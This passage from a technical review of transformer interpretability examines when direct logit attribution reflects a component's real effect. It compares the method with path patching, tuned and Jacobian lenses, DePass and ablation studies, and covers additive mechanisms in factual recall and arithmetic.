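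Path patching requires more compute than DLA. Testing all 144 heads against one receiver takes two shared runs and two more per head, or 290 runs for each pair of prompts. The analyst also has to choose the receivers and a second prompt. A poor choice of second prompt can hide a head's role, since a head that writes the same thing on both prompts shows no effect.

This search did not find everything either. Wang and colleagues looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some sets left the circuit's lead and the model's lead as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original lead. For the MLP layers, they measured only direct effects and the effects of removal, and left closer study to future work.

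### Reading meaning into an early write

DLA can miss an early component's role, and it can also suggest a role the component doesn't have. Multiplying any write by the unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens, and the top few may look meaningful even if the model never uses the write as those tokens suggest. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that early layers are especially prone to this because each layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can read, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding.

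In the earlier example, the unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "Rome". If an early MLP layer writes (−1, 2), it adds 0 to the "Paris" logit and 1 to the "Rome" logit, so the write appears to favor "Rome". But if a later head reads this write, and its value and output matrices together swap the two numbers, the head writes (2, −1), which adds 3 to the "Paris" logit and 1 to the "Rome" logit.

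If the MLP layer writes at " Tower", only the route through the head reaches the prediction, and the write raises the lead of "Paris" by 2. If it writes at the last position and the head attends fully to that position, the direct route lowers the lead by 1 and the route through the head raises it by 2. DLA's −1 is then a correct direct contribution, but it has the opposite sign from the MLP layer's total effect, which is +1.

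Huang and colleagues criticise how direct logit attribution treats components that act through later layers. If an MLP layer affects the model's output mainly through a later head, they multiply what the layer writes by that head's value and output matrices before applying the unembedding. They argue that applying the unembedding directly interprets a side effect and produces an "illusory" interpretation. They also say that many studies justify such interpretations only by how plausible the results look.

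One way to learn which routes matter is to write the model out as a program with a separate variable for each route, then remove as many routes as possible while the program still makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from about 16 million lines to three.

The method has limits even when the route is known. If a head averages several positions and a second MLP layer processes the average, you can't work out the result by passing each position's write through that layer separately. Huang and colleagues' software shows a warning in such cases.

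They tested the method only on small models trained on artificial tasks, with normalisation replaced by a linear step. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where models could handle longer inputs than those in training, and failed on the three where models couldn't. Their objection to naive readings follows from the algebra, so it doesn't depend on these experiments. But the experiments don't measure how often published readings are wrong for this reason.

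### Following a write through later layers

If the route is known, multiplying the weights along it is enough. Suppose a component writes c at some position, and a later head attends to that position with weight α. If V and O are the head's value and output matrices, the contribution to token t through this head is

contribution = α (O V c · uₜ) / s

This leaves out the normalisation of the head's input, which adds another frozen divisor and gain. A similar product shows how two writes affect where a head attends. If a enters the query and b enters the key, their contribution to the attention score is

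score = (Q a) · (K b)

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, again before scaling. This is a number of attention units, not logits, and softmax prevents a simple conversion from one to the other.

When the route isn't known, the weights can suggest where to look. Elhage and colleagues measure K-composition between an earlier and a later head as

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK combines the later head's query and key matrices, W_OV combines the earlier head's value and output matrices, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtract the value expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, the only strong links were K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads, which turned out to be a previous-token head and induction heads. They later reported that a software bug had introduced an error into the figure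 showing these scores. In any case, the weights show only that one head could read another, not that it does so on a given prompt.

Elhage and colleagues also devised term importance analysis, which measures the total effect of longer routes without listing them individually. They run the model once, save every attention pattern, and reuse those patterns in all later runs. In the second run, they save each head's output but add zero to the residual stream in its place, so only the direct route from embedding to logits remains. In each later run, they save the new outputs but add the ones from the previous run, which allows routes through one more head. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of the routes just added.

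"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reran its attention-only model with saved attention patterns and found that two-head routes added little. The saved patterns already include the previous-token head's influence on where the induction heads attend, so the test covers only V-composition and can't detect the link that makes induction work. It also relies on the model being linear once attention is fixed, which MLP layers prevent.

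**The tuned lens.** Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, learn a correction for each layer instead of tracing routes:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Here h is the residual stream at that layer. The matrix A and vector b are trained to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Replacing c with A c in the DLA formula would apply the same correction to a single write.

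In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differ from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the tuned lens greatly reduces this gap. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens's output tend to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, not to describe what later layers do. If information about France usually comes before the answer "Paris", the lens may learn to map that information directly to "Paris". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output when a prompt required unspoken intermediate steps.

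**The Jacobian lens.** Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained matrix with an average derivative:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over t′ ≥ t

The derivative describes how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer and position t shifts the final stream at the same or a later position t′. J is the average of this derivative over positions and 1,000 prompts. The lens applies J to the stream at that layer, followed by the final normalisation and the unembedding. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

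*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the lens's logit for one token, which splits into writes in the same way as an ordinary logit. A single write c contributes

(J c · ũₜ) / ρ(J h)

where ũₜ is the token's unembedding vector with the final gain folded in, and ρ(J h) is the root mean square of J h. These contributions add up to the lens's logit at that layer, not to the model's actual logit.

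The derivative includes changes in where later heads attend, at least small ones. Gurnee and colleagues also computed the lens with attention patterns frozen, and their qualitative results held, which suggests that those results don't depend much on changes in attention.

A linear approximation can be poor for a large write, and the averaged derivative describes a direction's usual effect, which may differ from its effect on a given prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged derivative to the best linear readout and finds that they differ when activations are not Gaussian or later layers are non-linear. The lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and its standard form covers only concepts that fit in one token.

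*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual stream into pieces, such as the output of each head in a layer plus one piece for everything else, and carries them separately through the rest of the model. It fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the actual run, so each later head can process the pieces separately and the results still add up to that head's output.

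MLP layers need an extra rule, because their neurons are non-linear. Hong and colleagues keep each neuron's actual activation and divide its output among the pieces. If neuron n has input vector fₙ, piece m, written cₘ, receives the share

share(m, n) = exp(fₙ · cₘ) / Σₖ exp(fₙ · cₖ)

The shares sum to one, so the pieces always add up to the model's residual stream, and their final contributions add up to the logit.

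But the shares can be wrong even though their sum is exact. All shares are positive, so a piece that inhibits a neuron still gets some credit for its output. A piece's share also depends on how many other pieces there are. If one piece has a dot product of 3 with the neuron's input vector and one other piece has 0, the first gets 95% of the output. If 100 other pieces have 0, it gets only 17%.

DePass's rankings can still be useful. When Hong and colleagues masked the heads and neurons it ranked highest in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy on the name task and on factual questions fell more sharply than when they masked those ranked highest by gradients or activation size.

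The methods differ in cost and in how they treat attention:

| Method | Attention | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Products of weights | Frozen for values; scores studied separately | A few matrix products per route |
| Term importance analysis | Frozen | One run to save the patterns, then one per route length |
| Path patching | Can change at the receiver and after it | Four runs for one sender and receiver |
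| Tuned lens | No explicit routing | 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens |
| Jacobian lens | Can change slightly, then averaged | Derivatives on 1,000 prompts |
| DePass | Frozen | One run carrying every piece separately |

The S-inhibition heads mainly change where the name movers attend, so freezing attention hides most of what they do. DePass would count only what later layers copy or compute from these heads' outputs. The Jacobian lens allows attention to change, but its averaging would probably cancel much of this effect, because steering attention away from a position lowers the logit of a different name on each prompt. Path patching found these heads because it changed the name movers' queries on individual prompts and let their attention change in response.

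## Checking the contributions against interventions

Several studies from 2026 compared contributions with the measured effects of interventions, and their results differed widely. In two language models, the contributions of whole layers had almost no relation to the effect of removing those layers' outputs. In other models, the heads and neurons with large contributions were ones the model needed. Much of the difference comes from where the components are in the model, how many the researchers removed at once and what baseline they used.

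### Early layers and late layers

In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared DLA with measured effects in SmolLM3-3B (36 layers) and OLMo3-7B (32 layers), using 64 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. At one position, they subtracted a layer's write from the residual stream and ran the remaining layers, leaving earlier positions unchanged. The measured effect is the resulting change in the centred logit of the token the model had predicted. They did the same for each layer's attention and MLP parts, then correlated the measured effects with those predicted by several methods.

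| Method | SmolLM3-3B: layer | Attention | MLP | OLMo3-7B: layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Attribution patching | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| LexFrame | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.14 means DLA accounts for about 2% of the variation in the effects. The Jacobian lens, which uses one average map per layer, does little better.

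Attribution patching multiplies a component's write by the gradient of the logit at that layer. The gradient accounts for effects through later layers, but the method assumes that the total effect is proportional to the write. The method works much better for attention than for MLP layers, whose writes are apparently too large or too varied in effect for a linear approximation.

LexFrame, Gu and colleagues' own method, runs the residual stream with and without the write through the model's remaining layers, then takes the difference between the token's two final logits. The position under study can still attend to earlier positions. As a simplification, LexFrame replaces the attention outputs at those earlier positions with a linear estimate fitted on other text, so they no longer exchange information with one another.

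This repeats most of the computation that produces the measured effect, so a high correlation is not surprising. The approximation may also be unnecessary for testing a single write. If the keys and values of the earlier positions are in memory, computing the exact effect takes only one pass of one position through the remaining layers. The more useful result for users of DLA is that the direct route explains little of the effect.

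The low figures for DLA are averages that weight early and late layers equally. They leave out the last layer, where nothing comes after the write and the prediction is exact. Each correlation compares positions within a single layer, so it tests whether DLA identifies the tokens on which that layer matters more, not which layers matter most. Gu and colleagues apply the final normalisation to the stream at the layer itself, so their divisor differs from the usual frozen scale.

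Their measurements of direction suggest that agreement should improve towards the output. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, the direction that most increases a token's logit is on average 75 degrees away from the token's unembedding direction (a cosine of 0.26). Four layers before the end, the angle is still at least 41 degrees (a cosine of at most 0.75).

A neuron in the last MLP layer has no later layers to act through. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied such neurons in an eight-layer transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. Each of the model's main tokens places one digit in one cell, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the last MLP layer that each activate when a particular cell has only one legal digit left.

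Multiplying these neurons' output vectors by the unembedding gives an average of +3.00 for the nine tokens that fill the neuron's own cell, and about zero for tokens that fill other empty cells. To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one legal digit left. On each board, they took the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and set them to their average activation. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell's correct digit rose by 0.66.

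DLA therefore predicted the sign and the target correctly. The sizes differ because the +3.00 comes from the weights alone, whereas the contribution on an actual run also depends on the neuron's activation, which multiplies that value. The study selected neurons that were at least 3 units more active, on average, when their cell had one legal digit than when it had any other number. A difference of 3.8 units would turn 3.00 into 11.4, although ten cells have two such neurons and the normalisation scale may also change.

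A neuron's contribution here depends heavily on which rival token is used for comparison. The neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell almost equally, so it contributes almost nothing to the difference between the correct digit and a wrong digit in the same cell. By that stage, the model already ranks the correct digit first among the nine in 98.77% of cases. The neuron helps determine which cell the model fills next, and its contribution is large only when compared with tokens for other cells.

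DLA contributions also agree with interventions before the last layer. In the middle of the same model, Kniazev and Fijalkow found heads that attend to particular rows, columns or boxes. According to DLA, these heads lower the logits of digits already there, which would be illegal moves, and raise those of missing digits. If that is right, ablating a head should make the illegal moves more likely. To test this, they replaced three heads' outputs with averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the change in the illegal moves' logits.

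| Head | Region it attends to | Change in that region | Change in a control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

All three heads behaved as their contributions suggested, even though two to four layers follow them. This shows that a middle-layer head's contribution can be a good guide to its effect. It doesn't show that this is usually so, because the heads were hand-picked from a small model and tested on one narrow task. The test also compared the direction of the effects but not their sizes.

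### Single heads and groups of heads

Gema and colleagues' score for retrieval heads also predicts the effect of ablation well, provided they ablate many heads together. In their benchmark, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" in the one relevant sentence of a long text and write in the direction of the answer, "Yuki".

The researchers measured the fall in Qwen3-8B's overlap with the correct answers, from 0.401 to zero, on 800 test prompts that they had not used to choose the heads. Ablating only the top five heads reduced the overlap to 0.321, while ablating random groups of up to 50 heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

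The ablation replaces each head's query with an average query and leaves its value and output matrices unchanged. The head still produces an output, but the content of the question no longer determines where it attends. This tests whether the heads need to attend to the right positions, which is not quite the same as testing whether their outputs are needed.

Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time. They ran each prompt with and without the relevant sentence, copied one head's activation from the first run into the second, and measured how far this restored the correct answer's lead. In Qwen3-8B, the top ten heads by this test and the top ten by contribution had two heads in common. In Gemma-3-12B, they had three. Two random sets of ten from Qwen3-8B's more than one thousand heads would usually share none, so the overlap is better than chance, but a high contribution is still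 a poor basis for calling any particular head important.

They give three sources of error in the contribution score: the missing final normalisation, later attention heads that amplify or cancel a component's output, and later MLP layers that transform it. A learned linear map such as the tuned lens could in principle correct for the normalisation and the attention heads, but not for the MLP layers, which are non-linear. The errors should be largest for early heads, which have the most layers after them. In Gemma-3-12B, for instance, the contribution score ranks several heads in layer 0 highly but patching doesn't, possibly because later layers change what these heads write before it reaches the output.

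However, single-head patching can also miss heads that matter. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and each would write twice as much if the other were missing. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the lead by 4. This self-repair could explain why the layer-0 heads have no visible effect on their own, and Gema and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

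Ablating a group has the opposite weakness. Even if 50 heads are essential together, some of them may do nothing. So Gema and colleagues describe their top heads as collectively important, without claiming that each one matters.

A ranking based on single ablations can fail too. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) study a transformer that does symbolic regression, the task of finding formulas that fit data. They replace one component's output and record the change in the logit. This is an ablation score, though they call it "direct logit attribution". They conclude that it captures correlations rather than causes.

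The components they study also sit in the model's encoder, a separate network that affects the logits only through a decoder, so DLA in the usual sense would give them no direct contribution. Van Breda and Acar did find that restoring components in order of their single-ablation effects worked badly. When they started with every component replaced, restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and they had to restore nearly all of them to recover the model's performance. This is a reason to test groups of components, but it isn't evidence against DLA.

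### Raw contributions and contrasts

A component can help produce an answer even when its direct contribution lowers that answer's logit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 27B. The researchers add a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's residual stream and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The model never reports one without an injection, and in the experiment described here it reported one in 39.5% of trials with an injection.

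To find out how, the researchers ranked learned features of the later MLP layers by their contribution to the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". They then changed the features' activations in runs with an injection, with ten trials for each of 100 concepts.

The researchers' "ablation" resets a feature to the activation it has without an injection, rather than to zero. Resetting the 200 features with the most positive contributions made no meaningful difference, but resetting features from among the 200 with the most negative contributions reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the negative features' contributions toward "No" ought to make "Yes" more likely, but resetting the features doesn't necessarily remove those contributions.

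Many of the negative features are most active when there is no injection. They act as gates that keep the model's default answer at "No", and an injection suppresses them. Suppose a gate contributes −4 to the "Yes" minus "No" difference in a normal run and −1 after an injection. DLA on the second run gives −1, so the gate seems to count slightly against "Yes". But its change from the normal run raises the difference by 3, and resetting the gate removes that increase. Copying the gates' suppressed activations into runs without an injection made the model report a thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

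For the same reason, the positive features may contribute to the output even though resetting them had no effect. If a feature contributes +2 with or without an injection, resetting it changes nothing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the injection does activate at least some of these features. But the experiment measured whether the full reply reported a thought, so a small change in the logits could also have gone unnoticed.

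The gates rely on features in earlier layers to detect the injection. These features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. Resetting about 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Because they act through the gates, their direct contributions to "Yes" and "No" don't show this role. The researchers looked for evidence carriers partly by comparing features' output directions with the directions that activate the gates.

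A contrast also accounts for some of the success of Gema and colleagues' score. It subtracts what a head would contribute from an average stretch of the text:

score = C_passage − (n / (N − n)) × C_rest

n is the number of tokens in the relevant passage, N is the number in the whole text, and the two Cs are the head's contributions from the passage and from everything else. In the paper's illustrative example, 12 relevant tokens out of 3,000 contribute 4.7 and the rest contribute 58.3. Ordinary DLA would give the head 63.0, nearly all of it from irrelevant text. Scaled to 12 tokens, the contribution from the rest is 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5.

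Gema and colleagues tested how much the contributions themselves add by keeping the contrast but replacing contributions with attention weights. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads ranked this way left an overlap of 0.148, compared with zero for the contribution score. In Qwen3-32B, the overlaps were 0.346 and 0.077. The two measures did about equally well in two other models. The contrast probably explains part of the improvement, because the attention-only contrast in Qwen3-8B also did better than the best earlier attention-based score, which left an overlap of 0.292.

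In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only contrast did better. Ablating its top 20 heads left an overlap of 0.118, while ablating the top 20 by contribution left 0.369. To test whether ignoring the later layers caused this, Gema and colleagues put each write through a tuned lens. The correction closed much of the gap for the largest groups of heads, but the first few heads selected by the corrected score mattered less than those selected by the uncorrected one. The corrected scores were still highest in the late layers, with two additional heads in layer 11. A better linear readout therefore explains only part of the exception.

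Choosing heads because they write towards the answer, and then showing that ablating them makes the answer less likely, risks circularity. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the lowest scores, which were all negative. The overlap stayed near its normal level, as it did when they ablated random heads. They argue that the lowest-scoring heads also write strongly towards the answer, but from the wrong part of the text.

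That argument has a gap, because a head also gets a negative score if it writes against the answer when it reads the relevant passage, and nobody would expect removing such a head to hurt retrieval. A stricter control would match the two groups on their total contribution to the answer. Other evidence does support the selection, since ablating the top heads left simple arithmetic and recall of memorised facts near their normal levels, so the ablation didn't just break the model.

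When DLA and patching disagree, the patch may have removed the behaviour under study. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines prompts in which some worked examples contradict others. If you patch clean activations into a head that registers the conflict, later heads no longer have a conflict to resolve. The answer improves, so the patched head appears to resolve the conflict itself. The paper uses logit attribution instead, because it measures what each head contributes while the conflict is still there.

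### Estimating many interventions at once

Testing every head exactly often takes too much compute, so researchers use attribution patching to choose which heads to test. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, and they estimate each patch's effect by multiplying the gradient by the change the patch would make to the activation.

The estimates can be very good. For Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared them with exact single-head patching and found a correlation of 0.983. The two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.60, which suggests that the estimates are reliable for the large effects but rank the many small ones poorly.

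Attribution patching's estimates can also be bad. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied attribution patching and exact patching to the layers of π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. For one of several types of change to the input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, while exact patching found a negative one. Even without that type, the correlation between the two methods' results was only 0.097. Attribution patching includes the indirect routes that DLA leaves out, but its estimates still need to be checked with exact patching on a sample of components, including some with low estimates.

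### A procedure for checking contributions

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most compute, so that if an early one fails, you can skip the rest. The compute estimates assume 100 prompts and GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. A run means processing one prompt once.

1. Check that the contributions, plus any constant for the token, add up to the model's own logit or logit difference. This takes the original 100 runs and some arithmetic. If they don't add up, there is no point in interpreting them yet.

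2. Change the input. Run prompts that should make the contribution disappear or switch to another answer, such as one about the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower, and some unrelated text of the same length. A contribution that stays the same is a constant preference. One alternative for each prompt costs another 100 runs.

3. Try several answers. Compare the chosen token with at least two rivals and with the average of the vocabulary. This needs no new runs, because the writes are already in memory. Also include prompts with different correct answers, at one run each, so that fixed preferences tend to cancel.

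4. Ablate components one at a time. First compute the direct effect from the stored final state, then rerun the later layers to get the total effect. Testing all 156 components on every prompt takes 15,600 runs, although a shortlist of 20 needs only 2,000. The shortlist should include some early components with contributions near zero, since DLA is most likely to overlook those. For larger models the cost rises quickly. Gema and colleagues estimate that patching every head costs about a hundred times as much as computing their score.

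5. Ablate the top components together, in groups of increasing size. A group takes one run per prompt however many components it contains, so five sizes cost 500 runs. It helps to try more than one replacement value. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how their contributions differ between two conditions, then both sets the selected heads' writes to zero and replaces them with averages from the opposite condition. The two can disagree, because other heads may preserve the answer when a write is missing but not when it points to a different answer. The paper uses the summed contributions to choose heads and doesn't assume that they equal the effect of the intervention.

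6. Compare the result with random groups of the same size. Draw them from the same layers as the real group, because late heads may have larger effects whatever they do. With 20 random groups, a group that did no better than chance would beat all of them about one time in 21. This costs 2,000 runs for each group size. A further test on an unrelated task shows whether the ablation damages the model in general.

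Random components are a safer control than the lowest-ranked ones. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) ranked the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B by their measured effect on the choice of diagnosis codes for hospital patients. Ablating the top eight heads removed 62% of the model's preference for a code's first letter, and ablating eight random heads removed almost none. But ablating the bottom 40 removed 89%, because that group included heads with large effects on the model's output in general.

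Saha Roy also measured every head's effect at positions in ordinary prose where the model wasn't choosing a code. Even there, 309 heads had statistically significant positive effects on a randomly chosen letter, and 282 had negative ones. Subtracting each head's effect at these positions from its effect on the real choice removes much of this background. The same subtraction would work for contributions, and would need only one run per additional prompt.

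7. Report enough for someone else to repeat the comparison. That includes the prompts, the position, the target and rival tokens, the treatment of the final normalisation, and any gap in the sum. For the interventions, give the replacement value, the single and group effects, and the results for the random groups. List the components whose contribution and total effect have opposite signs, since an average correlation would hide them. Write out the formula as well. As van Breda and Acar's paper shows, the name "direct logit attribution" doesn't always mean the same measurement. This step needs no further runs.

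## When a sum of contributions explains a prediction

A list of contributions may add up to the model's logit difference, but treating those contributions as votes requires three further assumptions that the sum doesn't guarantee: that each component would have written the same thing whatever the others wrote, that the list divides the model into parts with distinct functions, and that removing a contribution would change the total by exactly that amount.

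*Summing Up the Facts* contains a toy example in which all of these conditions hold, where a model judges whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant 1.5 is subtracted. The number 12 scores 0.5, so the model answers "true", while 8 and 9 each score −0.5, so it answers "false". Removing the part that detects multiples of 3 would lower the score for 12 to −0.5, as the sum predicts, and the model would get it wrong.

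The final residual stream is always a sum, but the components that feed it can combine their inputs in other ways. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the possible combinations ADDER, OR and AND gates. For example, a component might add 4 to an answer's lead when two earlier components both supply it with input.

| How the inputs combine | Both present | One removed | Both removed |
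|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER: each adds its share | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| OR: either is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AND: both are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 |

DLA uses only the run with both inputs present, where the three rows are the same. Removing one input from a normal run has no effect on an OR gate, and restoring one input to a run that lacks both has no effect on an AND gate. Only additive inputs have a partial effect in both tests, so both tests are needed to identify them.

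### Recalling facts from several weak signals

Factual recall is the best-supported case of an additive prediction. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their 106 prompts cover ten relations, including capitals, sports and universities. They found four mechanisms at the last position:

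- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things the model associates with it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this whatever the prompt asks. A head that retrieves "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks which country Jordan is from.
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
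- MLP layers also promote many countries.

Italy belongs to both groups, so it gets support from all four. The same thing happens inside a single mixed head, L22H15, when the prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. The head adds 1.08 to the logit for "games" and 1.03 to the logit for "basketball" from the relation words. It adds about 0.27 to "games" and 0.40 to "basketball" from the name. The total is higher for "basketball" (1.43) than for "games" (1.35), although the relation words alone add more to "games".

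The model's highly ranked wrong answers support this account without relying on DLA. For a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the top three tokens are "France", then "Belgium", which fits only the relation, and "Paris", which fits only the subject.

Subject heads contribute 18% of the correct answer's centred logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower the logit. To test whether the prediction depends on each mechanism, Chughtai and colleagues cut its direct path to the logits and measured the rise in loss. The table shows three of the eight relations they report.

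| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Every cut raised the loss, but by very different amounts. Subject heads matter little for sports, and relation heads matter little for nutrients, so the overall shares don't describe any one relation well.

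Cutting only a component's direct path to the output leaves the other components' outputs unchanged. Chughtai and colleagues chose this method because self-repair would otherwise hide the effects. The results show that each term in the final sum is necessary for the answer, but the experiment holds the other terms fixed, so it can't test whether they would otherwise change.

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by swapping the outputs of the top five between prompts about different subjects. Performance on sports did not fall on average, and the logit difference for countries fell slightly. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, however, one head attends only to the relation words but still promotes basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation words to the name, the head promoted the same sports for every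 player. Information about the player had already moved to the relation words, so this head's contribution depended on the subject.

Later papers, such as *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), still describe factual recall as additive. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested additivity more directly, using prompts about facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The year can influence the answer directly, when the last position attends to it, or indirectly, through the tokens of the name, which attend to the year in early and middle layers.

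In four models of seven to eight billion parameters, they blocked all attention to the year, then left open each route alone, both routes or neither, the combinations needed to tell an ADDER from the other gates. They measured how much opening the routes increased the correct answer's lead over the answer for another year. In three models, the gains from each route alone added up to within 5% of the gain from both together. In the fourth, a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the sum was 7% too low. The sum was also fairly accurate on single prompts, with a median error of 0.05 to 0.07 against median joint gains of 0.34 to 0.81.

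Neither route seems to be a backup for the other. When Niwa and colleagues removed the year's influence from the name's tokens, the direct route's contribution did not change significantly in any model. But the two routes together gave only 69% to 90% of the gain in the unmodified model, so the year also acts through other positions.

A DLA table would not have revealed this sum, because the parts that add up are routes and no row of the table corresponds to a route. The information that the last position receives from the year barely affects the logits until MLP layers at that position transform it. Supplying the signal for the right year restored at most 1% of the difference in the answer's lead when those layers' outputs were held fixed, and 37% to 49% when they could change. DLA would attribute most of this effect to the MLP layers, which may also be processing information from the other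 route.

### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

In arithmetic, many more components contribute to the prediction. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers. For instance, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range.

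Suppose this neuron adds 1 to each of those numbers, a second adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to every number from 140 to 160. The correct answer, 158, gets 3 and no other number gets more than 2, even though no single neuron favors 158 over all the other numbers.

Projecting a neuron's output vector onto the number tokens, as DLA does, shows which answers the neuron promotes, but not whether the model relies on it. To test that, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter, then replaced everything else with averages. The remaining circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.96, and keeping only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers was enough for a high score.

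The 96% score is based on the correct number's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it doesn't mean 96% of answers were right. If the correct number has a logit of 19.6 and the top number has 20, the ratio is 0.98, but the model's answer is wrong.

The removal experiments come closer to testing the votes. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into heuristics according to when they were active. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy more on problems where it applied than on others. The average drop was 29 percentage points from about 95%, so the remaining heuristics could often produce the answer without it. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply.

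They also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower. The sum therefore gives some information about the errors that a count of neurons doesn't, although a slight difference can't explain most of them. The sum also misses part of what the neurons do, because many neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers write information for later layers and do not promote answers directly.

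Follow-up work suggests that these neurons are meaningful units. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that each of three Llama-3 models uses a small set of them across equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The copied activations come from late layers of that run, so they may already encode the answer. The result shows more clearly that these neurons can carry an answer between formats than how they compute it.

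Researchers still disagree about whether this is the whole mechanism. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether the addition circuits found so far are unique and faithful, because carrying is essential to the standard method of addition. A bag of heuristics needs no carrying if enough ranges and endings overlap on the right number. But showing that this could work doesn't rule out another mechanism operating beside it.

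### Sums that exist in any network

These studies needed interventions because the structure of a transformer doesn't guarantee that its parts act additively. John Hewitt makes this argument in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. If the writes up to some layer are the columns of a matrix H, the residual stream there is

h = H·1

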